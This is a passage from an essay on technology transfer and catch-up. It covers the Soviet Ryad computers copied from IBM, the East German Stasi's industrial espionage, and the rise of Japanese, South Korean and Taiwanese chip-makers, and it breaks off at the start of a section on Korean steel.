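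In late 1967, A. A. Dorodnitsyn of the Soviet Academy of Sciences told American businessmen that his government would build a family of modern computers. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) gives two reasons for copying IBM's System/360. The design was already proven, which would save development costs, and compatible machines could use IBM's huge stock of software. Some Soviet specialists strongly opposed copying because they found it degrading. In *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the CIA judged that the wish to avoid risk had mattered even more than the software.

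The planners called the family the Unified System, or Ryad, which means "row" or "series". Its starting date is uncertain. Soviet officials later dated the decision to December 1969, when the allies signed an agreement, but Holland (1974) noted in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* that a senior official had leaked the decision years earlier.

Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland reluctantly joined the Ryad project in late 1968. They had their own computer programmes, and most had bought licences for Western-style machines that were incompatible with Ryad. Hungary built the smallest model from a French design, while Bulgaria, Poland and Czechoslovakia worked on versions of the next two. East Germany took the medium-sized ES-1040, and the Soviet Union kept the two largest models. The allies also made tape drives, printers and other equipment. According to the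 Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, the most fruitful cooperation was with East Germany on engineering and with Bulgaria on magnetic disks and tapes.

### Three years late

The Soviet government planned to begin series production in 1970. In August 1973 the CIA estimated that the programme was at least three years behind schedule and that only several dozen machines had been built in the Soviet Union.

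Ryad was not short of money or staff. Dorodnitsyn had estimated its cost at 10 billion roubles, and Soviet sources said 300,000 people were working on it across the bloc, compared with about 172,000 in the American computer industry.

Parts were scarce, however. Ryad needed integrated circuits, multilayer circuit boards and magnetic disk drives, and in 1967 Soviet industry made none of these in quantity. To build 3,000 of the simpler Ryads a year, it would have needed 50–60 million integrated circuits and 10,000 disk drives. In 1972 it produced hardly any disk drives and 30–40 million circuits, which also had to supply the armed forces and other users. One mid-sized Ryad cost about $1.2 million, five times as much as its IBM counterpart. The main computer factory, in Minsk, therefore went on making an obsolete model.

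The bloc hoped to have 35,000 Ryads in operation by 1980. It built about 5,000 in the five years after the machines appeared at a Moscow exhibition in 1973.

### What IBM's documents could not supply

The bloc obtained IBM computers, manuals and confidential documents both legally and illegally. According to the CIA's 1980 report, the documents helped more than the machines. With the B-29, the aircraft itself had helped more, and Tupolev's engineers measured it piece by piece. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360, but Ryad's designers mainly reproduced what IBM's computers did, using the same instructions and data format with different circuits.

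Some of IBM's software was useless on the Ryad computers because their circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's. In most System/360 models, a layer of software called microcode breaks each instruction into small steps timed to suit the hardware. Soviet engineers seem to have tried IBM's microcode on an early Ryad model anyway, which may explain why the first machines failed. They then had to write their own.

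The operating systems, which manage a computer's memory and run its programs, were easier to transfer. An East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system. Yet Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Small differences in hardware caused countless faults, and young programmers found the work tedious. The CIA also blamed inexperience in assembling and testing large software systems, skills it thought were hard for engineers to learn from publications.

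The time Soviet specialists needed to adapt IBM's software to their hardware is a good example of a tacit barrier, because a program is already written down in full. They had studied the software within a year or two of its release and understood it at least superficially. But IBM's own programmers would also have needed time to adapt it to unfamiliar hardware.

Published knowledge could also mislead. Western articles had praised circuit boards with many layers, and Soviet engineers used twelve layers in the large ES-1050. American designers had meanwhile lost enthusiasm for this approach because each extra layer meant more faulty boards. They typically used no more than four layers for this kind of circuit. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had not noticed the change. Engineers seldom publish an article when they give up a method, but anyone working beside them would soon find out.

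East German engineers did better. Their circuit boards were close to Western quality, and the ES-1040 was somewhat faster than its nearest IBM equivalent, though the IBM machine was old by then. The East Germans had more experience with precise manufacturing and better access to Western technology.

### Copying chips

Chips were harder to copy, because a factory has to make the whole circuit in one piece. Soviet engineers copied a standard series of logic chips from Texas Instruments, and their first published circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. The factories then had trouble making the chips, and later versions had an extra transistor to keep the circuit switching quickly. American manufacturers could get this effect by adding traces of gold to exactly the right parts of the chip. Soviet factories probably couldn't control this process well enough, so the designers changed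 the circuit instead.

Soviet engineers then copied microprocessors, which put a computer's central processor on one chip or a few. The K580 was a copy of the Intel 8080, which came out in 1974. *A Tale of the Mirror World* dates the copy to 1977 and the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) to 1978, a lag of three or four years. The CIA thought a team needed one to four years to reverse engineer a microprocessor. As with the logic chips, the engineers adapted American designs to Soviet manufacturing processes.

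Many Soviet processors used several simple chips where a Western company would have used a single complicated one. The CIA attributed this to weaknesses in manufacturing. Diagrams of newer Western chips were easy to obtain in the 1980s, but Soviet factories did not have the equipment to make the small features those chips required.

East Germany's attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip, which stores about a million bits, shows what a chip-maker wanted from spies. American and Japanese companies already had prototypes by late 1984. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, to supply documents and samples in 1987. A 2017 draft of Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* quotes the historian Kristie Macrakis on what followed. An agent code-named Zelter delivered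 information on manufacturing in May 1988, and the Stasi recorded a sample chip that June. Another agent, Joker, supplied the technology for the chip in September. According to Stasi records, these deliveries only partly met the request. Zeiss therefore waited about 18 months for manufacturing information because it was hard to steal, before facing any difficulty in using it.

### How far behind by 1985

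In March 1985 the CIA estimated how far the Soviet Union lagged behind the United States in civilian computing.

| Product | Soviet lag by first delivery |
|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 4–7 years for individual copies |
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Ryad mainframes | 7–8 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

The CIA dated these lags by first delivery, so they don't reflect how many machines were made or how reliable they were. The Soviet Union's main minicomputers, for example, were copies of the American company DEC's PDP-11. Soviet officials hoped to produce 1,000 minicomputers a year by 1982, but customers around the world already had almost 100,000 PDP-11s by the end of 1981.

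The Soviet lag was longer when measured by volume and quality as well, because Soviet factories took longer than American ones to get from the first delivery to regular output of reliable machines. To account for this, the CIA added about four years to its estimate of the lag in mainframes, bringing it to 11 or 12 years, and at least several years to its estimate for memory chips.

It expected the American lead in all the main fields to grow by one to three years by 1986. The 1980 report had already predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Both forecasts relied heavily on catalogues, brochures and other published claims. The CIA had not examined a second-generation Ryad and thought the published specifications overstated its performance, so the true lag may have been longer.

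### The factory at Yerevan

The Soviet Union once got a complete Japanese memory factory. The plant, at Yerevan in Armenia, made plated-wire memory, which stores data in a thin magnetic film on fine wires. The memory was expensive, but it kept its contents without power and withstood radiation, which made it attractive to the armed forces.

A Japanese company built the Soviet Union a turnkey plant for plated-wire memory and supplied enough documentation for the Soviets to build duplicates. It handed over the plant in December 1976, the year it stopped making plated-wire memory itself. The contract called for a capacity of 120 million bits a year, more than the Japanese plants could produce. In its first 18 months the Soviet plant made fewer than eight million bits, under 5 per cent of the contracted capacity for that period.

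The CIA's 1985 report attributes the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese equipment. If so, the trouble resembled that of the Stalingrad tractor plant, where American advisers could not make up for badly rolled steel. A foreign contractor can pass on the know-how for running a factory without passing on the know-how its suppliers need. Inexperienced staff may also have contributed, since the Soviet Union had already had trouble making plated-wire memories. The contract's high target also makes the result look worse, but even a much lower target would have been far out of reach.

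### What the Stasi's spies were worth

Individual thefts reveal little about whether industrial espionage is worthwhile. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) measured the effect of espionage across East German industry, using a Stasi database that survived the fall of the regime by luck. Between 1968 and 1989, Stasi staff logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West, recording the date, source and keywords for each.

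Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 of these items to 16 industrial sectors. They then compared the flow of stolen information with changes in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. In simplified form, they estimated:

change in log(*W* / *E*) = *a* + *b* × *S* + other factors

*W* and *E* are West and East German productivity in a sector, and *S* is the amount of stolen information received earlier, relative to the sector's output. A negative *b* means the gap closed faster, or widened more slowly, in sectors that received more information. The other factors included the size of the gap at the start and each country's patent applications, used as a measure of its own research.

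According to the published study, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. For example, a ratio of 40 per cent with espionage would have been about 35 per cent without it. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15 per cent higher with espionage than without it.

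The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that the government already favoured with funding, in which case the effect of the funding would be wrongly attributed to spying. To reduce this risk, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants who had been active at the start of the period, and again using the times when informants stopped reporting. In the 2017 draft, both methods gave somewhat larger effects. They also tested for an effect on West Germany's gap with other developed countries, which East German spying should not have changed, and found none.

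A relatively small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the gain. The returns were also larger in sectors where East Germany lagged less far behind West Germany, as one would expect if stolen documents are most useful to engineers who already know the industry. But about 100,000 of the items concerned computers and electronics, a sector where West German output per worker averaged about seven times the East German figure. The Stasi therefore put its largest effort into an industry that was poorly placed to use the results, although the quantity of material may have partly made up for this.

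Macrakis had judged the Stasi's high-technology spying a failure because secrecy hindered research and stealing displaced East Germany's own innovation. Glitz and Meyersson's draft also found that espionage tended to crowd out ordinary research, but they considered the programme a success overall. Their result is hard to reconcile with the claim that what can be stolen is worthless without tacit knowledge. The gain was also modest, given that the Stasi's spying brought in thousands of items a year over two decades.

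### Why the bloc stayed behind

Export controls did hurt the Soviet bloc. CoCom, a committee of Western governments, restricted sales of advanced technology to the bloc, and by 1973 the Soviet Union had been unable to buy a complete factory for integrated circuits. It did get a good deal of American, European and Japanese chip-making equipment, some of it illegally. The United States tightened its rules in 1979 and again after 1981, but this doesn't explain why Ryad was already about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. The controls also don't explain the slow progress with operating systems, since much of IBM's software was in the public domain.

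Central planning made most other problems worse. Managers had to meet production quotas, often at the expense of quality, and had little to gain from trying anything new. Design institutes sometimes designed computers that factories could not build without changes, and secrecy led separate teams to solve the same problems. These were failures of organisation rather than a lack of know-how, but they also stopped know-how from spreading. Planning can't be the whole explanation, because results varied within the bloc. For example, Bulgaria began making a large disk drive about four years before the Soviet Union announced its own.

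Low volume slowed learning more directly. A chipmaker's yield is the share of its chips that work. American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to their enormous output, which let them quickly find the steps that were ruining chips. Western and Japanese companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Soviet engineers therefore had far fewer failures to learn from, and poor yields kept output low. South Korea's Samsung, which sold memory chips worldwide, progressed much faster in the 1980s.

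The lag also reflects the choice to copy IBM's machines while IBM kept releasing new ones. IBM was delivering the System/370 before the bloc delivered its first copies of the 360. The second generation of Ryads, based on the 370, also came seven to eight years after the originals. Measured by first deliveries, the bloc was replacing its mainframes about as quickly as IBM, so the gap stayed about the same. Copying had also made the bloc dependent on IBM's future decisions. IBM was moving more and more of its operating systems into confidential microcode, and the CIA expected Soviet spies to go after it just to keep the next Ryads compatible.

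## Entry into chip-making in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

The South Korean company Samsung was about four years behind the leaders when it sold its first memory chips in 1984, and it caught up in about ten years. Japanese companies had overtaken the Americans before that, and a Taiwanese company now leads the world in making advanced chips. Soviet memory chips were still several years behind American ones in 1985. Unlike the Soviet bloc, all three countries could buy Western licences and equipment openly, hire people who had done the work before and sell their chips abroad.

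### Why yield matters more than design

A chip factory makes hundreds of copies of a circuit at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines coat the wafer, print patterns on it, etch it and heat it in a long series of steps. A latecomer can buy the circuit design or work it out from a finished chip, but the yield, the share of chips that work, depends on how well the factory carries out every step.

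Small errors multiply. Suppose a process has 200 steps and each ruins 0.5 per cent of the chips that reach it. The yield is then:

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the factory cuts the loss at each step to 0.1 per cent, the yield rises to 82 per cent, and it gets more than twice as many saleable chips from the same wafers at much the same cost. But the steps that need fixing are hard to find, because each one ruins few chips and the damage may not show until someone tests the finished product.

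Engineers usually raised yields by experimenting at length with details of the process, according to *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics*, a history of the Korean chip industry (Kim, 1997). What they learned was largely specific to their company and hard to transfer, so if tacit knowledge is a serious barrier in any industry, it should be one in chip-making.

Japan and South Korea caught up in one product, DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. A DRAM has a simpler design than a microprocessor, so a good manufacturer can compete without the best designers. A new generation with four times the capacity came out roughly every three years. Generations are named for their capacity, so a 64K chip stores about 64,000 bits and a 1M chip about a million.

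### Japan takes the lead in memory

Hitachi made its first DRAM in 1973, three years after the American company Intel, and designed it to match Intel's 1K chip. The date comes from *World Top Position in DRAM*, a memoir by a former Hitachi manager from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. American companies had been fairly generous with licences. *The Asia Boom*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a Korean executive who complained that they had licensed many technologies to Japan but were now less willing to do the same for Korea.

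Licences did not close the gap, because American companies kept bringing out new chips. Japanese companies had nearly caught up on the 1K chip when the Americans released the 4K, and the same thing happened with the 16K (Shin, 2015, *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*). The Japanese companies then began working on the 16K and 64K chips at the same time.

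One reason for the change was alarm about IBM. In 1974 Japanese officials and companies learned that IBM was planning a new generation of large computers with far better memory. According to *History of Semiconductors*, a series by the Japanese chip executive Okuyama, Japan had just finished developing 4K chips and, at three years per generation, would have reached 1M in 1988. IBM seemed likely to get there in about half the time.

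The Japanese government responded with the very-large-scale integration (VLSI) project of 1976 to 1980. VLSI means packing huge numbers of components onto one chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC, Toshiba and a state institute sent researchers to a joint laboratory. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, the laboratory's director, Yasuo Tarui, attributed part of its success to choosing basic problems that all the companies shared.

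Historians disagree about how much the project contributed. The museum calls it highly successful, but Shin cites later research showing that joint laboratories received only 15 to 20 per cent of the budget and that the companies really cooperated only on electron-beam equipment. Okuyama gives more credit to two other laboratories set up at the same time, one shared by Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric and the other by NEC and Toshiba. They worked on turning the 64K and 256K chips into practical products. Shin thinks the project mattered mainly because it pointed the companies towards the next generation and better manufacturing. Hitachi's own 64K programme began only in July 1978 and had a chip by May 1979, so the shared research had two years to help, but nobody can say how much it did.

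In 1980 the American computer company Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers, and found that the best American supplier's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese supplier's. The Japanese chips were also cheaper. Japanese engineers can't have got this quality from their American licences, since American firms had not achieved it. They had worked out for themselves how to run a better factory, partly by drawing on their companies' experience of mass-producing consumer electronics.

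Japanese chip-makers also had more money to invest. Between 1973 and 1978 they put 17.8 per cent of their sales into plant and equipment, compared with 12 per cent in the United States. Most American suppliers sold only chips and cut investment in a recession, whereas the Japanese ones belonged to large electronics groups that could support them through it. Tariffs of 10 to 15 per cent protected their home market. When the industry moved from 3-inch to 5-inch wafers in the late 1970s, which promised more chips per wafer but risked low yields at first, the Japanese companies were more willing to take the risk.

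In 1981 Japanese companies had about 70 per cent of the world market for 64K memory chips. Hitachi was the largest producer, eight years after making its first, imitative memory chip. But Japan already had computer manufacturers and machine-makers when it began making chips, and by 1980 its chip companies were buying about half their equipment from domestic suppliers.

### Samsung's nine years of simple chips

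From 1965, American and then Japanese companies opened plants in South Korea to assemble chips with cheap labour, and the state started no significant chip research of its own in the 1970s, according to *The Korean Semiconductor Industry* (Mushkudiani, 2000). Even in 1983, processing wafers made up only about 4 per cent of the country's chip business.

Samsung entered in 1974 through a struggling company, Korea Semiconductor. Okuyama writes that Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, rejected the purchase, so his son, Lee Kun-hee, bought half the company with his own money. The son then made about 50 trips to Silicon Valley to look for engineers, but the factory was poorly equipped and kept losing money. He offered the American company Fairchild 30 per cent of the business in return for its 64K technology. The plan failed because Samsung had too little absorptive capacity. Its technical level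 was too low to use the technology, even with a willing teacher.

A new manager then concentrated on chips for watches. Samsung won 60 per cent of the world market for them and made a profit. The chips were simple, but they gave Samsung some experience of making its own chips, and it started the next stage with more experience than its Korean rivals.

### The 1983 decision

In February 1983 Lee Byung-chul, then 73, decided that Samsung would make memory chips. A government research institute argued in a confidential report that only a country with more than 100 million people, an income above $10,000 a head and a large domestic market could support such an industry, and Japan was the only country in East Asia that qualified.

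Samsung chose to buy technology rather than repeat Japan's research. It bought the designs for 64K and 256K DRAMs from Micron, a small American chip-maker, and much of its manufacturing technology from Sharp in Japan. Accounts differ on what Sharp supplied. Kim lists two other kinds of memory chip, while Okuyama says it was a general production process and the manufacturing technology for a 16K DRAM.

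Samsung also acquired know-how by recruiting people who had it. It set up a company in California and staffed it with Koreans who had earned doctorates in the United States or worked for American chip-makers. They developed chips there and passed them to the factory in Korea. One returnee, Lee Jong Gil, told the Los Angeles Times that Samsung had hired "lots of experienced engineers from the United States" for its first 64K chip. Samsung also offered high salaries to specialists from Toshiba, Hitachi and other Japanese companies.

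Samsung built the factory between 12 September 1983 and the end of March 1984. Okuyama puts the normal construction time in Japan or the United States at 18 months. Samsung took just over six by working day and night through the New Year holiday, using about 200,000 person-days of labour. The Stalingrad tractor plant was also built quickly, but Samsung's factory, unlike it, had its machines when it opened. Its yield reached 51 per cent in the fourth month of production and 75 per cent by September, about as good as that of Japanese companies.

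Samsung took only six months to acquire know-how that is supposed to be hard to transfer. Okuyama argues that American and Japanese engineers had built much of this know-how into the machines by 1983, so anyone with enough money could buy a complete set and start making chips.

### Why Hyundai had more trouble

Hyundai could buy the same machines as Samsung but did less well, which suggests that the know-how was not all in the machines. Like Samsung, it entered the business in 1983 and opened an outpost in Silicon Valley, but it made cars and ships and had never worked in electronics.

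Hyundai first tried SRAM, a kind of memory that is faster but harder to make, to avoid competing with the Japanese. It could not get a satisfactory yield until the end of 1985. It then bought designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but its yield on the 256K chip was less than 30 per cent. From 1986, Hyundai made Texas Instruments' 256K chips under contract. It learned the process from this work, and in 1988 it made its first profit and had the best yield in Korea.

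Hyundai's problems came only partly from inexperience. Its first SRAMs had faulty designs, and Vitelic's designs were unsuitable for mass production. Yield therefore depends partly on design, and a beginner may be unable to tell a good design from a bad one before paying for it. Hyundai needed about five years to do what Samsung, with its experience of watch chips and its better-chosen licences, had done in less than two. Money and machines were not enough by themselves. Hyundai's lack of experience delayed it by a few years and cost it a lot of money, but it kept its place in the industry.

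### Level by the mid-1990s

Samsung's lag behind the first commercial producer shrank with each generation of chips. *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008) lists that producer for each chip, which gives a common starting point for measuring the lag.

| Generation | First commercial production | Samsung's production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
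| 64K | Hitachi, 1980 | September 1984 | about 4 years |
| 256K | Fujitsu, 1983 | 1985 | about 2 years |
| 1M | Toshiba, 1986 | 1987 | about 1 year |
| 4M | Hitachi, 1989 | end of 1989 | less than 1 year |
| 16M | Hitachi, 1991 | 1991 | less than 1 year |
| 64M | NEC and Samsung, 1994 | 1994 | none |
| 256M | Samsung, 1997 | 1997 | none |

Other accounts give similar figures for the early generations. Lee Jong Gil thought Samsung had been nearly five years behind in 1983, and Moon's Korean newspaper article *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle* says the 64K chip cut the gap from ten years to four. The blog post *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009) puts the gap at two years for the 256K, one year for the 1M and six months for the 4M.

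The 4M figure is disputed. Kim also gives six months, based on Samsung's own material, and says the chip was ready in February 1988. In *Jump to becoming the World's Greatest Semiconductor Superpower*, ETRI, the state institute that ran a joint project to develop the chip, dates the project's success to February 1989 and admits to being a year behind. Both figures may be right, because ETRI was describing the whole project, in which Samsung was ahead of the other companies.

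Claims to have been first need more caution. Shin writes that Samsung was the first to mass-produce the 16M chip, in 1991, but Chuma and Hashimoto say it was Hitachi. ETRI and Moon both credit Korea with the world's first 64M chip, in 1992, but engineers had presented one at a conference by 1991. Samsung announced the first fully working 256M chip in August 1994, a year after rivals had begun presenting theirs. A company can usually choose a definition of "first" that favours it, because years can separate a laboratory sample, a chip with every cell working and a product on sale. The table is based only on commercial production, and by that measure Samsung had caught up by 1994.

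Samsung caught up with Japanese companies in manufacturing before it did in research. It presented few papers at the main chip conferences until the mid-1990s, and Chuma and Hashimoto consider Japanese companies to have stayed ahead technically even after they began losing the market. For example, Toshiba produced a sample 16M chip in 1989, slightly before Samsung did, and Toshiba's was much faster. Even so, Samsung had its own chip in mass production by 1991.

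### How Samsung saved time

Samsung copied Japan's method of developing two generations of chips at once. It also put its design and production engineers on the same site and had them work together from the start, so they found many manufacturing problems before production began.

According to Shin, when a fault appeared, other companies checked the most likely cause first, then the next most likely. Samsung would identify perhaps five possible causes and send people to investigate all of them at the same time. This is good evidence that a company can sometimes shorten a delay by paying for extra engineers. But Shin's evidence came from interviews with Samsung officials, who had reason to praise their own system. Knowing which five causes were worth checking also took experience.

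Samsung invested about 40 per cent of its chip revenue from 1987 to 1992, roughly twice the industry average. It moved early to 8-inch wafers, which needed 1.4 times the investment of 6-inch ones but were 1.8 times as productive. Equipment suppliers were short of orders and offered discounts, which reduced the investment needed to 1.2 times that for 6-inch wafers.

Samsung also made a lucky choice. By the late 1980s a memory chip needed more cells than would fit on a flat surface, so manufacturers had to either dig them into the silicon or stack them on top. Samsung and Hitachi chose stacking. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest producers, chose digging, but their yields fell and they had to switch in the middle of development. Samsung became the largest producer of DRAMs in 1992.

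Japanese engineers continued to help Samsung. In 1986 managers from Toshiba's chip division toured a Samsung factory under construction and in return showed Samsung their newest plant, at Oita. Samsung later hired the man who ran production there and built a factory with similar equipment. After Japan's financial bubble burst in the early 1990s, Samsung recruited engineers whom Japanese companies had laid off, and it eventually had 77 Japanese technical advisers. By then Samsung was less than a year behind, so these advisers cannot have been the reason it closed most of the gap. The specialists it hired in 1983 may have mattered more.

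South Korea's production of chip-making equipment and raw materials hardly advanced. In 1989 the country imported 97 per cent of the equipment and 90 per cent of the materials. Like the C919 airliner, Samsung's chips depended on supplies that only foreign companies could provide, though nobody was threatening to withhold them from Samsung.

### Early losses and joint research

Samsung had good yields within months but lost money for years. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 a year later, as demand for personal computers dropped and Japanese companies cut their prices. By the end of 1986 Samsung had lost about 200 billion won, or $250 million, on chips. Its investment in 1984 and 1985 was three times its chip sales.

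Other Samsung companies covered the losses. Most American manufacturers, which had no such support, gave up making DRAMs in these years. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to stop selling chips at very low prices. Japanese output fell just as demand recovered, and by late 1987 there was a shortage of 256K chips. Samsung recovered five years of investment in about a year. Its engineers would probably have caught up technically without the agreement, but the company might have given up first.

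The Korean government had little to do with the first phase. It became involved in 1986, when the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) began to coordinate work on the 4M chip by Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (later LG). The state paid about half of the project's cost of roughly $97 million.

Kim found much less cooperation in the project than ETRI suggests by presenting it as the foundation of Korea's success. Samsung had already begun its own 4M programme and refused to share what it knew, and the companies did all the work in separate laboratories. Still, each had to report its progress to a committee that included engineers from the other two. Hyundai and Goldstar learned a good deal about Samsung's methods this way, and officials thought the project's funding had shortened even Samsung's programme. The companies told Kim that ETRI's later projects for the 16M,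 64M and 256M chips were of no real use, and they seem to have stayed in them mainly to avoid offending the government.

### Taiwan learns from RCA

Taiwan began seven years before Samsung moved into memory, with a less ambitious product. In 1973 its government merged three laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which was to acquire technology for private companies too small to acquire it themselves. Taiwan already had plants that packaged imported chips. Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer who had worked at the American electronics company RCA, persuaded ministers to pay for a complete transfer of chip-making. He gathered other Chinese engineers working in the United States to advise on it.

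Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) signed a contract with RCA in 1976 after considering 14 companies. The institute chose CMOS circuits, which use little power and so suit electronic watches. More than 30 engineers went to the United States for training. One group learned design in New Jersey, another studied the manufacturing process in Ohio, and others trained in California and Florida, according to Asterisk magazine. Several already had American doctorates. Robert Tsao, later the head of a Taiwanese chip company, spent two months learning how RCA planned its production and brought home a full set of its rules.

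Tsao described the project in an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011). RCA would guarantee a yield only if ITRI bought the same equipment that RCA used, a condition much like Stalin's ban on changes to the B-29. But Taiwanese law required public bidding for large purchases. After weeks of arguing with the audit office, Tsao avoided the rule by buying through a government agency in New York, and was then under investigation for almost a year. The military also refused to let a tape containing a chip design leave the country, because it could not read the tape. It eventually posted an inspector at the institute, who was also unable to read it.

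None of this delayed the plant for long. It was making watch chips by the end of 1977, and its yield soon passed 70 per cent. Asterisk gives RCA's own yield as 50 per cent, and RCA had apparently guaranteed only 17 per cent. Huang's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* credits a disciplined workforce and dedicated engineers. Tsao pointed to the new equipment and RCA's low target, though he added that it was almost a waste to put people so talented into manufacturing.

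The result shows that people can learn a factory process well enough in about a year to outdo their teachers. But the process was old, so Taiwan had not caught up with the most advanced chip-makers. The narrowest lines on its chips were 7.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, compared with about 3 microns on advanced computer chips of the period, so the same component took up roughly six times as much space on a Taiwanese chip. Larger features tolerate more dust and less exact printing, which made 70 per cent easier to reach than it would have been at the frontier.

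The gap then widened. ITRI took three years to absorb the process and another three to pass it on to a private company, according to Wang's *Technology Transfer in Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry, 1974-1983* (2003). By then the leading American and Japanese companies had reached 1.5 microns.

### From UMC to TSMC

The private company was United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), which ITRI helped to found in 1980. ITRI probably kept the demonstration plant and competed with UMC for customers. Tsao, who ran UMC, said so, and Huang also mentions friction over this, though Asterisk says that ITRI gave UMC the plant. UMC started production in April 1982 and did well the next year, when telephone sales boomed and it made the chips for their dialling circuits.

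Meanwhile, ITRI took five years and $100 million to build a second plant with more advanced technology. In 1985 the government brought in Morris Chang, who had spent about 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run the institute. Chang recommended turning the new plant into a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies and sells none of its own. Customers could then hand over their designs without helping a competitor. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) opened as a foundry in 1987.

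Tsao claimed that the idea of a company that only makes chips designed by others was his. He said that he had sent Chang a similar plan in 1984 and that Chang had called it unworkable. Huang instead traces the idea to Carver Mead, an American professor who had lectured at ITRI in 1980. It suited Taiwan, whose engineers had learned manufacturing before design.

TSMC started with the ITRI plant, which it rented cheaply, and 500 to 600 trained people who came with it. The Dutch company Philips had wanted half the shares in exchange for its technology, but ITRI could show that it had already mastered some of that technology, and Philips settled for 27.5 per cent and paid in cash. Chang also recruited several managers he had worked with at Texas Instruments, as the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* notes.

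ITRI deliberately let its staff take their know-how to other employers. It aimed for 15 per cent of them to leave each year, and most went to Taiwanese companies. By the late 1990s, about 40 per cent of the managers in the neighbouring science park had once worked at ITRI. Japanese companies, by contrast, had tried to keep the engineers they lost to Samsung.

TSMC took another three decades to reach the frontier. It overtook Intel in the late 2010s, and at the end of 2023 it had 61 per cent of the world's foundry business. Samsung began making chips of the 3-nanometre generation in June 2022, so Asterisk exaggerates slightly in calling TSMC the only producer of the most advanced chips, but TSMC has had far more success with customers.

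### Comparing the three

| Date | Japan (memory) | South Korea (memory) | Taiwan (all chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | between 1970 and 1973 | February 1983 | 1976 |
| First working unit | 1973 | November 1983 | 1977 |
| Volume production | by 1978 | September 1984 | 1978 |
| Parity | about 1979 | between 1991 and 1994 | late 2010s |

The dates for Japan are Hitachi's, and those for South Korea are Samsung's. Counting from 1974 would double Samsung's time to parity, but the company was not trying to make advanced memory chips in the 1970s. Its failure to interest Fairchild suggests that it could not have made them even if it had tried.

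All three had working chips quickly. Samsung and ITRI, which had licences and teachers, each made a working chip less than two years after the decision or contract to do so, and neither had trouble with yield. Engineers passed on know-how across the Pacific in months, though they could hardly have written it down, when they were willing to share it or take a better-paid job.

Taiwan had the most thorough teaching of the three but took by far the longest to reach parity. It started with an old process, a budget of about $10 million and no large electronics company that could afford to lose money for years. South Korea had several such companies, and Samsung spent far more than $10 million on a single product whose design hardly differed between manufacturers. TSMC competes in processors and other logic chips, where there was no similarly standard product to concentrate on. Japan had the best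 start, with its own computer industry and equipment suppliers, and the industry it had to catch up with was smaller and younger than the one TSMC eventually overtook.

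## South Korean steel and shipbuilding

South Korea entered steel and large-scale shipbuilding about ten years before Samsung began making memory chips. The steelmaker POSCO produced its first iron in 1973, five years after it was founded. In 1974 Hyundai delivered an oil tanker from a site that had been bare ground three years earlier. Neither company had done such work before. Both bought foreign help openly and started production quickly, but they took decades to reach the frontier.

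### The Heavy and Chemical Industry drive

In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee announced the Heavy and Chemical Industry drive. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, traces it mainly to fear of North Korea. In 1969 President Nixon had said that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry, and its early attempts to make weapons had failed partly because the materials were poor. Planners therefore began with materials and components. They chose steel, other metals, ships, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, and borrowed parts of the programme from a 1958 Japanese plan.

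The government's main tool was cheap credit. "Policy loans" made up half of all domestic lending. They carried interest rates about five percentage points below normal and gave borrowers longer to repay. Companies in the chosen industries also paid less tax and could import machinery and materials with little or no duty.

In return, the government expected heavy industry to supply half of the country's exports by 1980, a target the industries passed by 1983. Exporting was a useful test of know-how, because foreign customers had no reason to accept bad steel or late ships. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024) adds that the government supported several companies in the same market, so they had to compete with one another. The drive ended after Park's assassination in 1979.

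POSCO and Hyundai were already building when Park announced the drive, so it does not explain how they got started. But the state had been backing them for years, as part-owner of POSCO and by approving the foreign loans for Hyundai's shipyard.

### A steelworks that nobody would finance

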